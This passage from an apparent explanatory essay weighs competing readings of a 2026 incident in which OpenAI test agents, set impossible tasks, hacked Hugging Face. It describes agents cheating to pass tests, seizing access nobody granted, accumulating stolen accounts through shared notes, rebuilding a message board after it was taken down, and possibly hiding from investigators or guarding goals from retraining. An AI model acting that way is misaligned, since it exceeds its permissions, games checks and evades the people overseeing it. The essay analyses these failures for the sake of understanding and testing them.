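4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same models, which puts military power within the group's reach.

The "50%" has no unit, and finishing the first half of a process is little evidence of how hard the second half will be. Cotra was comparing the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness with earlier cases. Her later steps also depend on how well people check their own systems over months or years, and a six-day attack is little evidence of that. Her best point is that the July agents put little effort into hiding from people, but she thinks they easily could have hidden if they had focused on fooling human investigators.

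OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cites impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

These three things weren't independent, so they would coincide more often than the 1 run in a million expected if each happened independently in 1 run in 100. An impossible task gave a persistent agent a reason to keep searching, and the search led it to the message board. None of the three was rare at OpenAI, where training had rewarded persistence and agents had been meeting impossible tasks and leaving notes since May. OpenAI's president sounded less sure that the attack was an outlier, and called it "indicative of the times we are in", according to Fortune (2026).

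A third group mainly sees a failure of ordinary engineering. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says of the agent, "It's not gone rogue." He thinks it did what it was asked to do, by cheating. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thinks OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only just started monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review who has argued against AI scare stories for years, blamed "human hubris, not rogue AI", though he also thought the incident had crossed a line.

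The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put this view more generally in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". If AI is a normal technology, how much harm it does depends largely on the access people grant and the controls they maintain. The July intrusion, which happened after the essay came out, fits this view poorly in one respect, because the agents obtained access that nobody had granted.

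The engineering view is less reassuring than it sounds. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) echoes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex, tightly connected systems. An accident that is normal in this sense will happen again, so it is not an outlier. Saxe himself called the incident an "inflection point in AI safety" because models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

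Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" as a description of behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also rejects the idea that the model simply did as it was told, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

### From one task to a lasting aim

The largest feared harms depend on an agent having an aim that continues after its task. The July agents broke rules to pass a test, and some volunteered to end their own runs, which an agent trying to survive indefinitely would have little reason to do. An agent that breaks rules only until its task ends is still dangerous, but it won't spend the next year preparing to take over a company.

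Longer tasks make this difference smaller, because the reason to avoid interruption lasts as long as the task does. Shared memory reduces it further. Suppose that on Monday the cluster agent finds an account that can cancel other people's jobs, and saves a note about it. On Tuesday a fresh copy reads the note and uses the account, and on Wednesday another copy adds a second account to the list. By Friday the agents have stolen access to a collection of accounts, though none of them planned to build one. In the Palisade Research experiment, an extreme version of this, each copy passed on a prompt that included the instruction to continue, so the model needed no lasting aim of its own.

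A chain of short-lived agents may do the same damage to the people affected as a single agent with a long-term plan, but the two would respond differently to attempts to stop them. Deleting the notes should end a chain that depends on them, while an agent with a lasting aim would try to rebuild them or hide a spare copy. The July evidence is ambiguous. Agents had a new message board running three days after OpenAI took the old one offline, but perhaps only because they had the same impossible tasks and training.

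The readings differ in what they predict, so further evidence could separate them.

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Major warning (Cotra) | Agents hide from human reviewers, or a group keeps running after its developer thinks it has stopped | Thorough outside audits keep finding no hidden agents as models improve |
| Outlier (OpenAI) | Similar models stay within bounds when one of the three conditions is missing | Similar attacks happen without impossible tasks or a message board |
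| Ordinary failure of isolation | Well-isolated tests of more capable models produce no escapes | Agents repeatedly get through several independent layers of security |
| Task-bound misconduct | Agents stop when told that the task is over or allowed to report failure | Agents keep collecting access after the task ends, with no notes telling them to |
| Lasting aims | Fresh copies pursue the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks and protect it from retraining | The goal disappears when researchers remove the notes or change the task |

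Some of these tests are already possible. When Anthropic gave its research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time, which supports the task-bound reading for that model. Cotra's prediction is harder to check, because a company's staff would see nothing unusual if agents did hide there successfully. A February without reports of hidden agents would count against her prediction only if people with access to the company's records had searched for them and could show that the search would have found them.
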